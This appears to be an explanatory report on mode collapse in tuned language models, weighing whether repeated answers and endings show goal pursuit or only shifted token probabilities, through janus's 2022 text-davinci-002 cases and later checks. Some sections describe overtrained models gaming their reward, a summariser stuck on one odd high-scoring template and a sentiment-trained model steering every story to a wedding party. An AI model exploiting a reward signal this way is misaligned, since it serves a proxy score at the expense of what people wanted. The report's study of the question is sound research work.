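# Does mode collapse in language models show goal pursuit or shifted token probabilities?

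## Language models, tuning and mode collapse

Mode collapse in a language model is a strong loss of variety, in which the model gives one or a few outputs where many would be acceptable. A present-day chatbot asked to name a tree will very probably say "oak", and will very probably say it again in later conversations. The raw text predictors that developers start from give much more varied answers, so something in the later training causes the repetition. Researchers have disagreed since November 2022 about what that is. Some interpreted the repeated answers and endings as a sign that the model steers its text towards an outcome. Others think a simpler explanation is enough, in which training has only changed how likely each word is.

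### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax formula turns the logits into probabilities by raising the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of them all. A sampling program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A page of prose takes several hundred draws. Each set of probabilities depends only on the text so far, so if a model aims at an ending, that aim must be part of the computation that produces the probabilities.

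Most sampling programs offer a setting called temperature, a number *T* that divides every logit before the softmax. With *z* for a logit and *p* for a probability,

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose that only three tokens could follow "My favourite colour is", with logits of 2, 1 and 0.

| Token | Logit | *T* = 0.5 | *T* = 1 | *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
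| green | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| mauve | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| Entropy | | 0.64 bits | 1.20 bits | 1.47 bits |

A low temperature shifts probability towards the most likely token, and a high temperature spreads it more evenly. The ranking of tokens never changes, so "blue" stays more likely than "green" at every setting. At temperature 0, by convention, the program always picks the most likely token.

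The last row gives the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread. It is the sum of each probability *p* times the base-2 logarithm of 1/*p*. An outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero, two equally likely outcomes have one bit and four have two bits. Three equally likely colours would have 1.58 bits, so at temperature 2 the example is still a little short of an even spread.

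Small differences in token probability compound over a long text. If the most likely token has a probability of 90% at each of fifty steps, the sampler will pick it at all fifty steps about once in 200 tries. At 99% per step, it will do so about three times in five.

### From base model to tuned model

Developers first train a base model, which learns only to predict the next token of existing text, much of it from the web. This report uses "tuned model" for any base model that has had further training to follow instructions or please raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows how a model of each kind responds to the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some notes on the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, answers in two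 sentences and stops.

OpenAI set out what became the standard recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The first step is supervised tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained its base model, GPT-3, on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step uses the same next-token prediction as before, on different text. It can remove variety on its own. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) points out that when each prompt has a single target answer, a model free to fit the data perfectly would end up giving that answer with probability one.

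OpenAI also used a variant called FeedME, which trains the model on human demonstrations and on model outputs that raters scored seven out of seven. The model still learns by imitation, one token at a time, but the texts it imitates now depend on human judgements of whole answers. OpenAI used FeedME to train text-davinci-002, the model behind the first reports of mode collapse.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains the model on scores for its responses instead of examples to imitate. The contractors ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI used rankings on about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a separate network that takes a whole response and predicts how much people would like it. The language model then wrote responses to new prompts, and a training algorithm made the higher-scoring responses more probable. Lambert notes that each update in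 supervised tuning acts on a single next token, while each update in RLHF acts on a whole response. This is much of the reason to suspect goal pursuit, since scoring the finished response means that training can make an early token more probable because of what it leads to.

A reward model only approximates what people like, and a language model trained hard enough against it will produce texts that score well but read badly. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions. The penalty is zero while the tuned model gives the same probabilities as the model it started from, and it grows as the two move apart. Dierking and colleagues note that as the penalty weakens, even a small gap in reward drives the probability of every response except the highest-scoring one towards zero. A later method, direct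 preference optimisation (DPO), makes the same trade-off between reward and distance but fits the model directly to the preference data, without a separate reward model. Many developers now add a round of reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

### What counts as mode collapse

In statistics, a mode is a peak of a distribution, the value that turns up most often. The phrase "mode collapse" comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators that train against a second network, which learns to tell generated pictures from real ones. Such a generator can end up producing only a handful of pictures that the second network accepts as real. A researcher who writes as janus applied the term to language models on 8 November 2022 in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post written while janus worked at the AI company Conjecture. The post describes mode collapse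 as "drastic biases toward particular completions and patterns".

Later authors have used the term in ways that can confuse the argument. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) describes mode collapse as overfitting to a small set of samples during training, which builds one of the disputed causes into the definition. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) counts tuned models' left-leaning political answers as an example, although a model can lean one way on average and still give varied answers. A safer definition refers only to the outputs and treats mode collapse as a loss of variety, whatever the cause.

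That still leaves three patterns under one name, and they need different evidence.

Mode collapse is easiest to see when separate samples resemble each other. A researcher sends one prompt many times, each time in a fresh conversation, and counts the distinct answers. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* takes its title from an example in fiction, a recurring lighthouse keeper called Elias.

A model can also reach the same ending by different routes. A researcher may change the opening of a story or a sentence in the middle of an answer, and the text still comes to the same close. *Mysteries of mode collapse* calls such an ending an attractor, a term from the study of dynamical systems. Here it means an output or pattern that text tends to reach from many starting points and after changes along the way. Janus reported that text-davinci-002 often returned to its original closing sentence after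 such edits. This pattern bears most directly on the dispute, because something that aims at an ending would be expected to return to it after a detour. But it is weaker evidence of goal pursuit than it looks, because things without goals can also return to the same place, as a marble does when it rolls back to the bottom of a bowl.

Repetition within a single text or conversation looks like mode collapse but may have little to do with tuning. *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (2026) compares how many different tokens six models use as they generate text. The only base model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept returning to a tight cluster of tokens, while a tuned model built from it used 311 distinct tokens, seven times as many. Tuned models could also be repetitive, and two of them were each the most repetitive of the six on one of the nine prompts. Repetition within one text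 therefore does not by itself show an effect of tuning, and it needs to be compared with the base model's behavior before it can support either explanation.

Raising the temperature mostly fails to fix mode collapse. A high enough temperature does change the output, so *Generative AI mode collapse*, an essay on gwern.net, overstates slightly when it calls the setting useless after tuning. But at any point in a text, most of the vocabulary would be nonsense, and a higher temperature makes thousands of nonsensical tokens more likely along with the few sensible alternatives. When one token has nearly all the probability, the text can become incoherent before those alternatives appear often.

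### Collapse in current models

Mode collapse still occurs in models newer than those in which janus first described it. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 language models 96 short requests for a one-word answer, such as "Name a tree", making each request eight times in fresh conversations. If all eight answers were identical, the share of distinct answers would be 12.5%. The share averaged 17% for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. Both models therefore gave between one and two different answers per request on average.

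The models also agree with one another. "Oak" made up 95% of all the trees they named, compared with 31% of first answers in an older survey of American undergraduates. When the models were asked to pick a word, 372 of 816 answers were "serendipity". Agreement between models is separate from repetition within one model, since each model could keep repeating an answer that no other model gave. The dispute about goals concerns what happens inside one model.

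Parikh reports that 47 of the 105 commercial services did not respond to a request for temperature 0, so nobody outside the companies knows which settings produced the answers. Among models that let users switch off step-by-step reasoning, most gave more conventional answers with it on. Some of the sameness may therefore come from how companies run the models.

Open models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers publish a copy after each stage of training. For OLMo 3.1 32B, Parikh found an average entropy of 3.19 bits per request in the base model, 1.35 after supervised tuning, 1.15 after DPO and 1.09 after reinforcement learning. This is equivalent to going from about nine equally likely answers to two and a half after supervised tuning, and then to about two. The first drop is partly an artefact, because a base model often doesn't treat the request as a question, and its irrelevant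 continuations are counted as variety. Entropy fell less in Tülu 3 8B, from 3.92 bits to 2.93 after supervised tuning, and was 3.00 at the end of training.

One-word answers are a narrow test, but longer texts show a similar pattern. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, collected more than 1.1 million poems from 16 tuned open-weight models, covering 15 poetic forms and 248 subjects. Every model used the word "light" in more than 40% of its poems, and the Ministral models began 16.8% of theirs with "in twilight's hush". Yet each model also rhymed thousands of different words across the collection, so rarer options were still available, though the models seldom used them.

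How severe mode collapse looks depends on how it is measured. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that different models give nearly interchangeable answers. The original researchers had converted answers into lists of numbers meant to capture their meaning and counted pairs above a similarity threshold as alike. Between 20% and 32% of answer pairs that expressed different ideas also passed that threshold, so much of the measured similarity came from answering the same prompt. A simple count still stands after this criticism. When asked for a metaphor about time, 15 models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 answers.

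### The disputed question

When a tuned model keeps producing the same answer or ending, it may be choosing each token for the later text that token leads to. Or tuning may only have changed how probable each token is given the text before it, with the repetition as a by-product.

A model that outputs only next-token probabilities could be either predicting text or pursuing an outcome. The two differ in how the model arrives at those probabilities, and the difference would show up in new situations. Given a prompt unlike anything in its training, a text predictor would continue with something plausible, whereas a model pursuing an outcome would find a way to steer the text towards its usual result, perhaps by steps that nobody had seen in testing. Anyone trying to predict a model's behavior in untested cases would therefore have to reason about the two differently.

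*Mysteries of mode collapse*, by janus, starts from the first of these pictures. It treats a base model as a simulator, where each sample continues the prompt into one of the many worlds consistent with it. The behaviour of text-davinci-002 looked to janus more like that of a "coherent goal-directed agent", though janus admitted that the significance of this was unclear. The observation was hard to dismiss because some of the repeated endings appeared on prompts that the tuning data had probably never covered.

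## The 2022 observations and how they held up

Janus collected most of the cases by hand, typing prompts into OpenAI's models and reading the replies in an interface that coloured each token by its probability. The post deliberately reports only observations, with far more examples than counts. Readers soon began to check the examples, and within two weeks janus had to withdraw one of the post's main assumptions, about how OpenAI had trained the model.

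Four models come up repeatedly. The table gives their training as outsiders later came to know it.

| Model | Training | Part in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| davinci | Base model, the original GPT-3 | Janus's usual comparison |
| code-davinci-002 | Later base model | Starting point of both tuned models |
| text-davinci-002 | Tuned with FeedME | Source of most of the 2022 cases |
| text-davinci-003 | Tuned with RLHF | Came out after janus's post; others used it as a check |

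All four models are now retired. OpenAI began withdrawing code-davinci-002 in March 2023, and its documentation page *davinci-002* describes a newer base model that replaces davinci. Outsiders can no longer simply rerun the prompts, so this report has to rely on the results published at the time.

### "Are bugs real?"

*Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that when janus asked text-davinci-002 "Are bugs real?" at temperature 1, nearly all the replies were alike. They stated that the question has no one answer, and the model often assigned a single next token a probability above 99%. "Are AIs real?" produced almost the same text. The base model davinci continued the bugs question in many different ways. Janus first guessed that tuning had taught the model a diplomatic reply to controversial questions, and that the bugs question was similar enough to trigger that reply.

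A commenter on the post then measured the probabilities. After two near-certain line breaks, the reply began with "Yes" 38% of the time and with "There" about 36% of the time, usually leading to some version of "There is no simple answer". Another 12% of replies were "Bugs are real". At temperature 0, the model affirmed that bugs are real. Asking it to answer clearly and concisely raised the share of straight answers above 95%. A second commenter got the same result and said that, after reading janus's post, they would have guessed the evasive answer appeared around 90% of the time.

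The exact wording may explain part of the gap. For a similar prompt, janus reported that the evasive opening had more than half the probability after the first line break.

According to the commenter's figures, the model had two or three likely openings, and after each one the rest of the reply hardly varied. The replies varied much less than davinci's, so this counts as mode collapse. But about half of them went straight to the correct answer instead of tending towards the evasive one.

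### The attorney who keeps leaving

A greentext is a story in the style of the web forum 4chan, written in short lines that each start with a ">" sign and usually narrated by someone called "anon". Janus tried to get text-davinci-002 to write one from the point of view of an attorney hired by Blake Lemoine, a Google employee, to represent Google's chatbot LaMDA. In sample after sample, anon left just as the story seemed to be getting started. Janus then restarted the text from a slightly later point and got essentially the same stories. In these, the Google employee was mostly "disappointed" or "relieved" at the news, and once "crestfallen".

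Janus found this much stranger than the replies about bugs. OpenAI's contractors had probably never written or rated a greentext about a chatbot's legal representation, so the model was unlikely to be copying an example from its tuning. The effects of tuning seemed to carry over to unfamiliar kinds of text.

The case weakened when someone gave the same story to an untuned model. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a March 2023 post from Conjecture, reports ten completions by davinci, each starting after a line in which the narrator reminds Lemoine that machines are not people and have no rights. In six, someone leaves or says he is leaving. Three others repeat endlessly, and one does neither.

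With six hits in only ten samples, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about a quarter and nearly nine in ten. The temperature was also only 0.3, which exaggerates whatever is already likely, so a token twice as probable as its rival at temperature 1 becomes about ten times as probable. The check shows that davinci, without any tuning, readily produced this ending at low temperature, but not that it did so as often as text-davinci-002 under equal conditions. The plot also makes the ending more likely, because an attorney who has just told his client's friend that the client has no rights has little reason to stay.

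Two comments under janus's post also suggest that the model wasn't pursuing a goal. One reader objected that each line in the collapsed stories followed naturally from the one before, so the samples gave no sign that earlier lines were preparing for the exit. Another reader asked the model for a *long* greentext and got decent ones at temperature 1. A model that had to reach the exit would presumably have reached it in those stories too, though perhaps later.

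### Random numbers and a loaded die

For the number test, janus wrote a question asking for a random integer between 0 and 100, followed by the start of a reply, "Ok, the integer is". The answer is a single token, so the model's probabilities for the tokens 0 to 100 show the full distribution without sampling. Ian McKenzie, who ran some of these experiments with janus, plotted these probabilities. The base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight peak at 42. text-davinci-002 gave 97 a far higher probability than any other number. Its ranking of the numbers also looked unrelated to davinci's, which may count against theories that tuning only amplifies what the base model found likely.

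The model's top number depended on the prompt. Scott Alexander's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* (Astral Codex Ten, September 2022) had described an earlier version of the experiment, in which the tuned model nearly always answered 63. It gave 63 a probability of 36%, and its next most common answer was 66. Across janus's own prompts, the top number was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability of about 10% to 70%. Small changes in wording mostly didn't change the top number but could reorder the numbers below it. An entirely different prompt often produced a new top number.

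People are bad at making up random numbers, so a model that predicts a person's answer ought to be biased as well. Janus tried to remove this human bias with prompts in which the speaker only reports the roll of a fair die. text-davinci-002 still gave the highest number the most probability. A commenter who repeated a six-sided version found that the model gave the six a probability of more than 73%, when the correct probability is about 17%. It is hard to see why a human rater would have rewarded this.

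When the prompt imitated a Python session in which a command prints a random integer, text-davinci-002 spread its probability more evenly than davinci did. The effect was much weaker when janus put the same code inside a chat. So the model could still produce a nearly even spread, and the collapse depended on what kind of text the prompt appeared to be.

Language models are generally poor at generating random numbers. *Can LLMs Generate Random Numbers?* (Hopkins, 2023) tested several ways of using them as samplers and found that they struggled to produce reasonable distributions. A tuned model's bias toward certain numbers is therefore weak evidence about the effects of tuning without a comparison to an untuned model.

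### The check of March 2023

*RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* redid that comparison with text-davinci-003 added. On janus's original number prompt, text-davinci-002 again collapsed to 97 and text-davinci-003 did not. A commenter under janus's post had already noticed this and thought the newer model's numbers looked much closer to davinci's. The commenter couldn't repeat the die test because text-davinci-003 gave almost no probability to the numbers one to six and a good deal to outputs such as "X" and a blank line to fill in.

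The March post also compared entropies on four prompts and found that the base model did not consistently have the highest. Two of the prompts came from janus, and the other two imitated a Python session and a command line, formats chosen because they look nothing like a request to a helpful assistant. Janus had already reported that a Python prompt mostly removed the collapse, so the overall result is weaker evidence against janus than it sounds. On the two prompts where janus had claimed a collapse in text-davinci-002, the March post also found that tuning appeared to have caused one.

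On another prompt, which asked for a number "uniformly at random", the base model had the lowest entropy of the three models. According to a later note, this result was weaker than hoped because text-davinci-002 did not seem to be answering with a number between 0 and 100. OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only some tokens, so every figure also had a margin of uncertainty.

Both posts had a problem with their choice of base model. Measuring the effect of tuning requires comparing the tuned model with the exact model it started from. Janus mostly used davinci, but OpenAI had built text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 on code-davinci-002, which had received additional training on next-token prediction. Any difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 therefore combines the effects of tuning and that extra training. The March post initially had the same problem, and its author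 added code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed it out.

The mistake probably did little harm to the random-number result. Janus already suspected in a footnote that code-davinci-002 was the real base, and reported that its number predictions were usually very similar to davinci's and also unlike those of text-davinci-002. The result for the bugs question is less certain, because janus published only the contrast with davinci. The greentext check is less affected, because it needed only one untuned model that reached the ending, and davinci did.

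### Higher temperatures and edited replies

Some readers had told janus that the collapse amounted to a lower effective temperature. Janus tested this idea on the bugs question by raising the temperature. At 1.4 the replies hardly changed. At 1.9 they soon became incoherent, but up to the first nonsensical token they still followed the usual reply that there is no universal answer.

The result at temperature 1.4 is roughly what the arithmetic predicts. If one token has a probability of 99% and another has the remaining 1%, a temperature of 1.4 only lowers the first to about 96%, and 1.9 lowers it to about 92%. The experiment shows that changing the temperature alone could not restore the base model's variety, which is a narrower claim than Janus's conclusion that the tuned model was not just a base model at low temperature. Janus noticed that most of the top alternatives at each point were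 still reasonable words, though their probabilities were close to zero. Deleting the most likely token each time wouldn't have been a general remedy, because that token is sometimes the second half of a word.

The edited replies were janus's main reason for speaking of attractors. Janus started from a temperature-0 reply to a variation of the bugs question. It closed by declaring it "up to the individual to decide whether or not they believe bugs are real". Janus then changed words in the middle and let the model continue from there:

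- In the first edit, janus replaced the word after "There is no one answer to this question since" with "bugs". The new text made sense of the change and closed with almost the same sentence in a different order.
- A larger edit had some people believing in bugs because "they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". The last sentence came back word for word.
- Janus showed three more edited replies, and in the last of them the model finally dropped the usual ending and concluded that bugs are probably real. Even there its token probabilities stayed very high.

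Janus wrote that the text departs from its usual course for as long as is necessary to make sense of the edit and then returns. Janus found nothing like it in the base model, even at low temperature.

This small experiment used one question and a handful of hand-picked edits, each of which can produce only one continuation at temperature 0. Neither the comments nor the March post reported repeating it. A learned template would also produce this result as readily as a goal would, since the question and most of the original reply were still in the model's context.

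### Cases from other people

Janus added some examples that others had found. Riley Goodside had posted attempts to make "GPT-3" describe the shapes of letters, and kept getting the same rectangles and lines in different arrangements. Janus recognised the style of text-davinci-002, and got much better descriptions by starting the prompt with a few examples that each described a letter differently. A commenter recalled another case from June 2022, in which Megan Kinniment asked the same model for Morse code. The output drifted towards "I CAUGHT THE FISH" whatever the message was supposed to be.

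Two further examples came from models that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning for too long. One summarized Reddit posts. OpenAI published samples in which its summaries follow a single odd template with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". The reward model scored this template highly, and the language model had stopped producing much else.

The other is the story of the wedding parties, which janus got from Paul Christiano, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI. OpenAI had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. The model's text then always ended up describing a wedding party, whatever the prompt. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model ended the story it had been given, printed a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding party.

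This case looks more like goal pursuit than any other from 2022. The ending was the same for every prompt, whereas text-davinci-002 had different habits for different prompts. The section break also looks like a way round an obstacle, as though the first story could not easily lead to a wedding. But the evidence is thin. Janus introduces the account with "something like this" and gives no samples or counts. As far as Christiano knew, OpenAI had not looked into the behaviour further. The prompts all came from one collection of fiction. Alexander also tells the story on Astral Codex Ten, with three asterisks for the section break, but he had heard it from janus, so the two versions are not independent.

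### The wrong training method

Janus first published the post as "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF". On 19 November 2022, eleven days later, janus announced that several credible sources had said text-davinci-002 was not an RLHF model. OpenAI's paper and documentation had encouraged the confusion, and janus had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people for months without anyone objecting. At the end of the month, OpenAI published an index of its models that listed text-davinci-002 under FeedME. Janus changed the post's title but left the body unchanged, asking readers to substitute "mystery method" wherever it mentioned RLHF.

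This correction leaves the observations intact but removes part of the reason for reading a goal into them. Janus wrote that the attractors had strengthened the suspicion that OpenAI had trained the model on outcomes, meaning scores for finished text. FeedME, however, uses ratings only to choose texts for the model to imitate.

RLHF could still have been involved indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI told a commenter that the top-rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those were RLHF models that had already collapsed, text-davinci-002 could have learned to imitate them from their samples. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* rejects this idea because text-davinci-003 was an RLHF model and did not collapse. This rebuttal is weak because text-davinci-003 came out later and can't have written the samples used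 to train text-davinci-002.

The March post gives a reason why RLHF might even preserve variety. The KL penalty limits the loss of entropy, because two distributions with a small divergence between them can't differ very much in entropy. Ordinary supervised tuning usually has no such penalty. The argument depends on how strong the penalty is, and the summariser shows what can happen when training goes too far. The post also concedes that OpenAI's report on GPT-4, published after the experiments, describes an RLHF model that was overconfident in its answers.

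### Different words, same ending

Gwern, who wrote *Generative AI mode collapse*, replied in the comments on the March post and was not persuaded. Gwern had just spent some hours trying to get waka, a kind of short Japanese poem, out of both tuned models. The older text-davinci-002 changed topics and even forms easily, but text-davinci-003 produced nothing usable, and its poems read like greeting cards. In gwern's experience, davinci was the most varied of the three models and text-davinci-003 the most collapsed, even though text-davinci-003 had passed the number test. Gwern allowed that janus might have been right about the phenomenon while relying on specific examples that were coincidences or would not replicate.

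In the reply, Gwern also objected that the March post had measured entropy only one token at a time. Gwern compared the model to a chess grandmaster playing a weak opponent, who may have many equally good moves at every turn, all of which lead to a win. Similarly, suppose a story contains ten points at which four wordings are equally likely. The entropy is two bits at each point, and the model can write just over a million different versions. If every version ends with a wedding party, the entropy of the ending is zero. A chart of token entropies would show the variety in wording but not that the ending is always the same.

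Gwern suggested measuring entropy over longer stretches, or comparing whole texts by their embeddings, which are numerical summaries of meaning. Schaeffer and colleagues later criticised this kind of summary. The March post's author had already tried OpenAI's embedding model and given up because it put similar completions far apart.

The objection is sound for stories and poems, but it does not restore the result about 97. A number is a single token, so the token's entropy is also the answer's entropy, and text-davinci-003 spread its probability more widely on that prompt. Both findings can be true, since a model may lose variety in poems and keep it in random numbers. Also, gwern's ranking rests on one experienced reader's impression of poems that nobody scored.

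### Which observations stand

The finding that text-davinci-002 collapses on short questions has held up. Two sets of measurements by commenters and the March post reproduced it on the bugs question, the die and the number 97. But the finding is limited to one model and certain prompts, and the best-known example did not recur in the next model in the series. The temperature results have also held up as janus described them, though they rule out less than janus thought.

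The greentext had been the main evidence that tuning creates endings in unfamiliar text, but it became much weaker evidence once davinci, a base model, produced the same ending at low temperature. The attribution to RLHF was wrong for text-davinci-002, though the overtrained summariser remains a documented case of RLHF causing something similar.

The edited replies are somewhere in between. Janus published the texts, so the model almost certainly produced them, but five hand-picked examples can't show how often an ending recurred or whether code-davinci-002 would have done the same. The wedding parties and gwern's evening with the waka are anecdotes that nobody recorded in a form others could check. Both concern the behaviour that matters most to the goal-pursuit account, in which different texts arrive at one kind of ending.

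## The case for goal pursuit

According to the goal-pursuit account, a tuned model repeats an ending because it chooses tokens for the later text they lead to. In 2022 this was more a suspicion than a theory. Janus gave the reasons for it in a few sentences, and readers of the post then supplied much of the argument, including a formula.

### Why janus suspected a goal

Janus started from how a good predictor behaves. Next-token training penalises a model for being more confident than the text warrants. Suppose half of all writers would continue a passage with one token and half with another. A model that gives each token a 50% probability receives an average penalty of 1 bit. If it gives one token 99% and the other 1%, the average penalty rises to 3.3 bits, because the token it gave 1% appears half the time.

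A base model should spread probability over several tokens wherever a prompt leaves the continuation open, but text-davinci-002 often gave a single token more than 99%. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus wondered whether such numbers should still be called probabilities. If the model is choosing tokens to pursue a goal, 99% only measures how consistently it chooses that token, not how likely the token is to come next in a text.

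The second reason janus gave was that the attractors looked like the product of training on scores for finished text. One reader suggested why text-davinci-002's habits varied with the prompt while the overtrained sentiment model always reached a wedding party. A model that aims to satisfy requests should answer different requests differently, whereas one that aims at a high sentiment score should write whatever the scorer most confidently rates as positive, which could well be a wedding however the story began.

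Text-davinci-002's near-certainty about its outputs shows that it was no longer a good predictor of ordinary text, which nobody disputed. It does not establish that the model was pursuing a goal, because supervised tuning alone can also produce near-certainty without one.

### A mixture of goals

A reader who writes as xuan proposed treating a language model as a mixture of conversational agents. The model behaves as if it first picks a goal that a writer might have and then writes as someone with that goal would:

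$$P(\text{text} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{goals}} P(\text{goal} \mid \text{prompt}) \times P(\text{text} \mid \text{goal}, \text{prompt})$$

Xuan wrote this as an integral but left the prompt out of the last factor. The prompt belongs there because a goal alone does not determine what a text is about.

For example, a story might open with two neighbours quarrelling over a fence. The numbers below are invented. The second and third columns show how likely each goal is in the base model and in the tuned model, and the last three show how writers with that goal would end the story.

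| Writer's goal | Base | Tuned | Warm ending | Comic ending | Grim ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 30% | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| Amuse | 40% | 5% | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| Frighten | 30% | 5% | 0% | 10% | 90% |

In the base model, the probability of a warm ending is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0, or 35%. Comic endings get 34% and grim ones 31%, so the entropy is 1.58 bits, almost the maximum for three outcomes. In the tuned model, warm endings rise to 82%, while comic endings fall to 13% and grim ones to 5%. The entropy drops to 0.83 bits even though writers with each goal still write exactly as before.

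Xuan thought human feedback would narrow the range of goals because raters gave a single score for overall quality. Only goals that scored well would remain, leaving "less gibberish, but also less of the plurality of realistic human goals". If Xuan is right, collapse should lessen when raters rate interest, helpfulness and accuracy separately, and when training imitates the full spread of their judgements instead of maximising one number.

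Gwern took a similar view but described it in terms of agents. A base model must infer from the prompt which of many possible writers produced the text. Tuning removes that uncertainty because every example reflects the same blend of raters' tastes, as though each prompt began with a hidden label naming the same agent. This also explains why text-davinci-002 could still produce fairly even random numbers in a simulated Python session. Python behaves the same for everyone, so knowing who is typing doesn't help predict which number the computer will print.

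Gwern proposed a remedy that would also test the idea, in which OpenAI could attach an identifying number to each rater's examples during tuning. If a hundred raters had each chosen a number by rolling a die, a model prompted for rater 101's answer would have no memorised answer to use, so it should spread its probability over all the numbers.

The formula can explain only a limited drop in entropy. If the tuned model in the example were certain that the writer wanted to reassure, the entropy would still be 0.47 bits, because writers with that goal don't all end their stories the same way. Narrowing the goals can give a token 99% probability only where nearly all writers with the remaining goal would use that token.

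A model can imitate a kind of writer without steering towards an outcome. Reassuring stories mostly end warmly, and a model can reproduce this without choosing any token for its effect on the ending. The two explanations lead to different predictions when a story takes an unexpected turn. Suppose the tuned model's story contains a grim scene that 2% of reassuring writers, 10% of amusing writers and 60% of frightening writers would have included. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the writer wants to frighten rises from 5% to 57%. If the model is only imitating a kind of writer, the story should now probably end badly, whereas a model steering towards a warm ending would steer the story back towards one.

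But the contrast fades as the starting probability of "reassure" rises. If that probability had started at 99.9%, it would still be about 98% after the grim scene, and the story would most likely recover without steering. A return to the usual ending therefore can't distinguish the two explanations unless the experimenter also knows the starting probability.

### Whether any goal favours 97

Another reader pointed out that xuan's model didn't seem to cover the case where text-davinci-002 is asked for a random number and answers 97. It is hard to name a conversational goal for which 97 is the best answer.

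One possible defence is that people who make up numbers have favourites. A base model may spread its probability across numbers because it averages over many people with different favourites, while a tuned model that has settled on one speaker would concentrate on that speaker's favourite. This would also fit the even spread in the Python session. It explains the die prompts much less well, because nobody in the text makes up the number.

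A better defence relies on how reward models work, but it doesn't explain the collapse in text-davinci-002, which OpenAI trained with FeedME instead of a reward model. A reward model scores each response separately, so varied answers score no higher than repeated ones. If it happened to score 97 slightly above other numbers, always answering 97 could be the best policy. The language model's goal would then be a high score, and the choice of 97 would come from a quirk of the reward model. Under FeedME, however, almost any sensible number could have received the top mark, and text-davinci-003, which was trained with a reward model, spread its answers more evenly on the same prompt.

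Defenders of the goal-pursuit account do better to give up this example. Anyone who has seen the answer can invent a goal that favours 97, but that goal doesn't help predict the answer to the next prompt. They also lose little by giving it up, because a one-token answer leaves hardly any later text to steer towards. The example hurts their case mainly by weakening other evidence. If text-davinci-002 could collapse this sharply on numbers without a goal, a collapsed story ending is weaker evidence that it had one.

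### Selection, behaviour and mechanism

People who call a collapsed model goal-directed may mean any of three things. The weakest claim, about selection, is that training favoured whole outputs for their results. A stronger claim, about behaviour, is that the model acts as if it were aiming at an outcome, for example by finding another route when something blocks the usual one. The strongest claim, about mechanism, is that something inside the model represents the outcome and causes the model to choose tokens that lead to it. Only the claim about mechanism fully matches the goal-pursuit account.

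The claim that training selected for outcomes and the claim that the model plans toward them need separate evidence. Training can select stories for their endings and still produce a model that has only memorised the usual shape of a story. A base model might also work out a rhyme before writing the line that leads up to it, even though nobody ever scored its poems. Janus observed the attractors in the model's behaviour and inferred that training had selected for outcomes.

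Janus's discovery that OpenAI had used FeedME does not refute the claim about selection, although it seemed to, because raters chose the samples for FeedME after reading them to the end. Suppose a story can open in two ways, and the model uses each half the time. Stories with the first opening earn the top mark 30% of the time, and stories with the second earn it 10% of the time. Three quarters of the stories with the top mark then have the first opening. A model trained to imitate those stories will learn to use that opening more often because of how the stories turned out, even though each training step only involves predicting the next token.

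The correction still matters because FeedME probably selects less strongly than RLHF. It treats two stories rated seven out of seven the same, even if one is happier. RLHF keeps scoring new responses as the model changes, so small preferences can build up over many updates. This makes runaway cases such as the wedding parties easier to explain under RLHF than under FeedME.

### Testing a story ending for agency

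Researchers have tried to replace the intuition that something "acts like an agent" with a test. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) counts as an agent any system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. In its main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right nine times out of ten, so going right gets the cheese 70% of the time. If someone reverses the odds and the mouse learns about it, the mouse should start going left. A rock that happens to block a pipe fails the test because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

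The training history matters too. Kenton and colleagues count the reinforcement learning process as an agent because it would produce a different policy (a rule for choosing actions) if the training environment were changed. The finished policy generally doesn't count, since it is frozen and can't adapt. In their view, much of the goal-directedness of simple agents often comes from the process that created them.

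If OpenAI had rewarded gloomy text when it trained the model that ended every story with a wedding party, the stories would presumably have ended differently, so the model and its training together pass the test. To test the finished model alone, an experimenter could change what its words lead to, for example by having a second writer cancel every wedding the model announces. The prompt could include several earlier stories in which this happened. A model aiming at a party should look for another way to reach one, while a model that has only learned a typical passage should go on announcing weddings. Even a frozen model could pass, because language models can pick up patterns from a prompt. But the earlier stories would have to show only failures, or the model could pass by copying a successful way around the cancellation.

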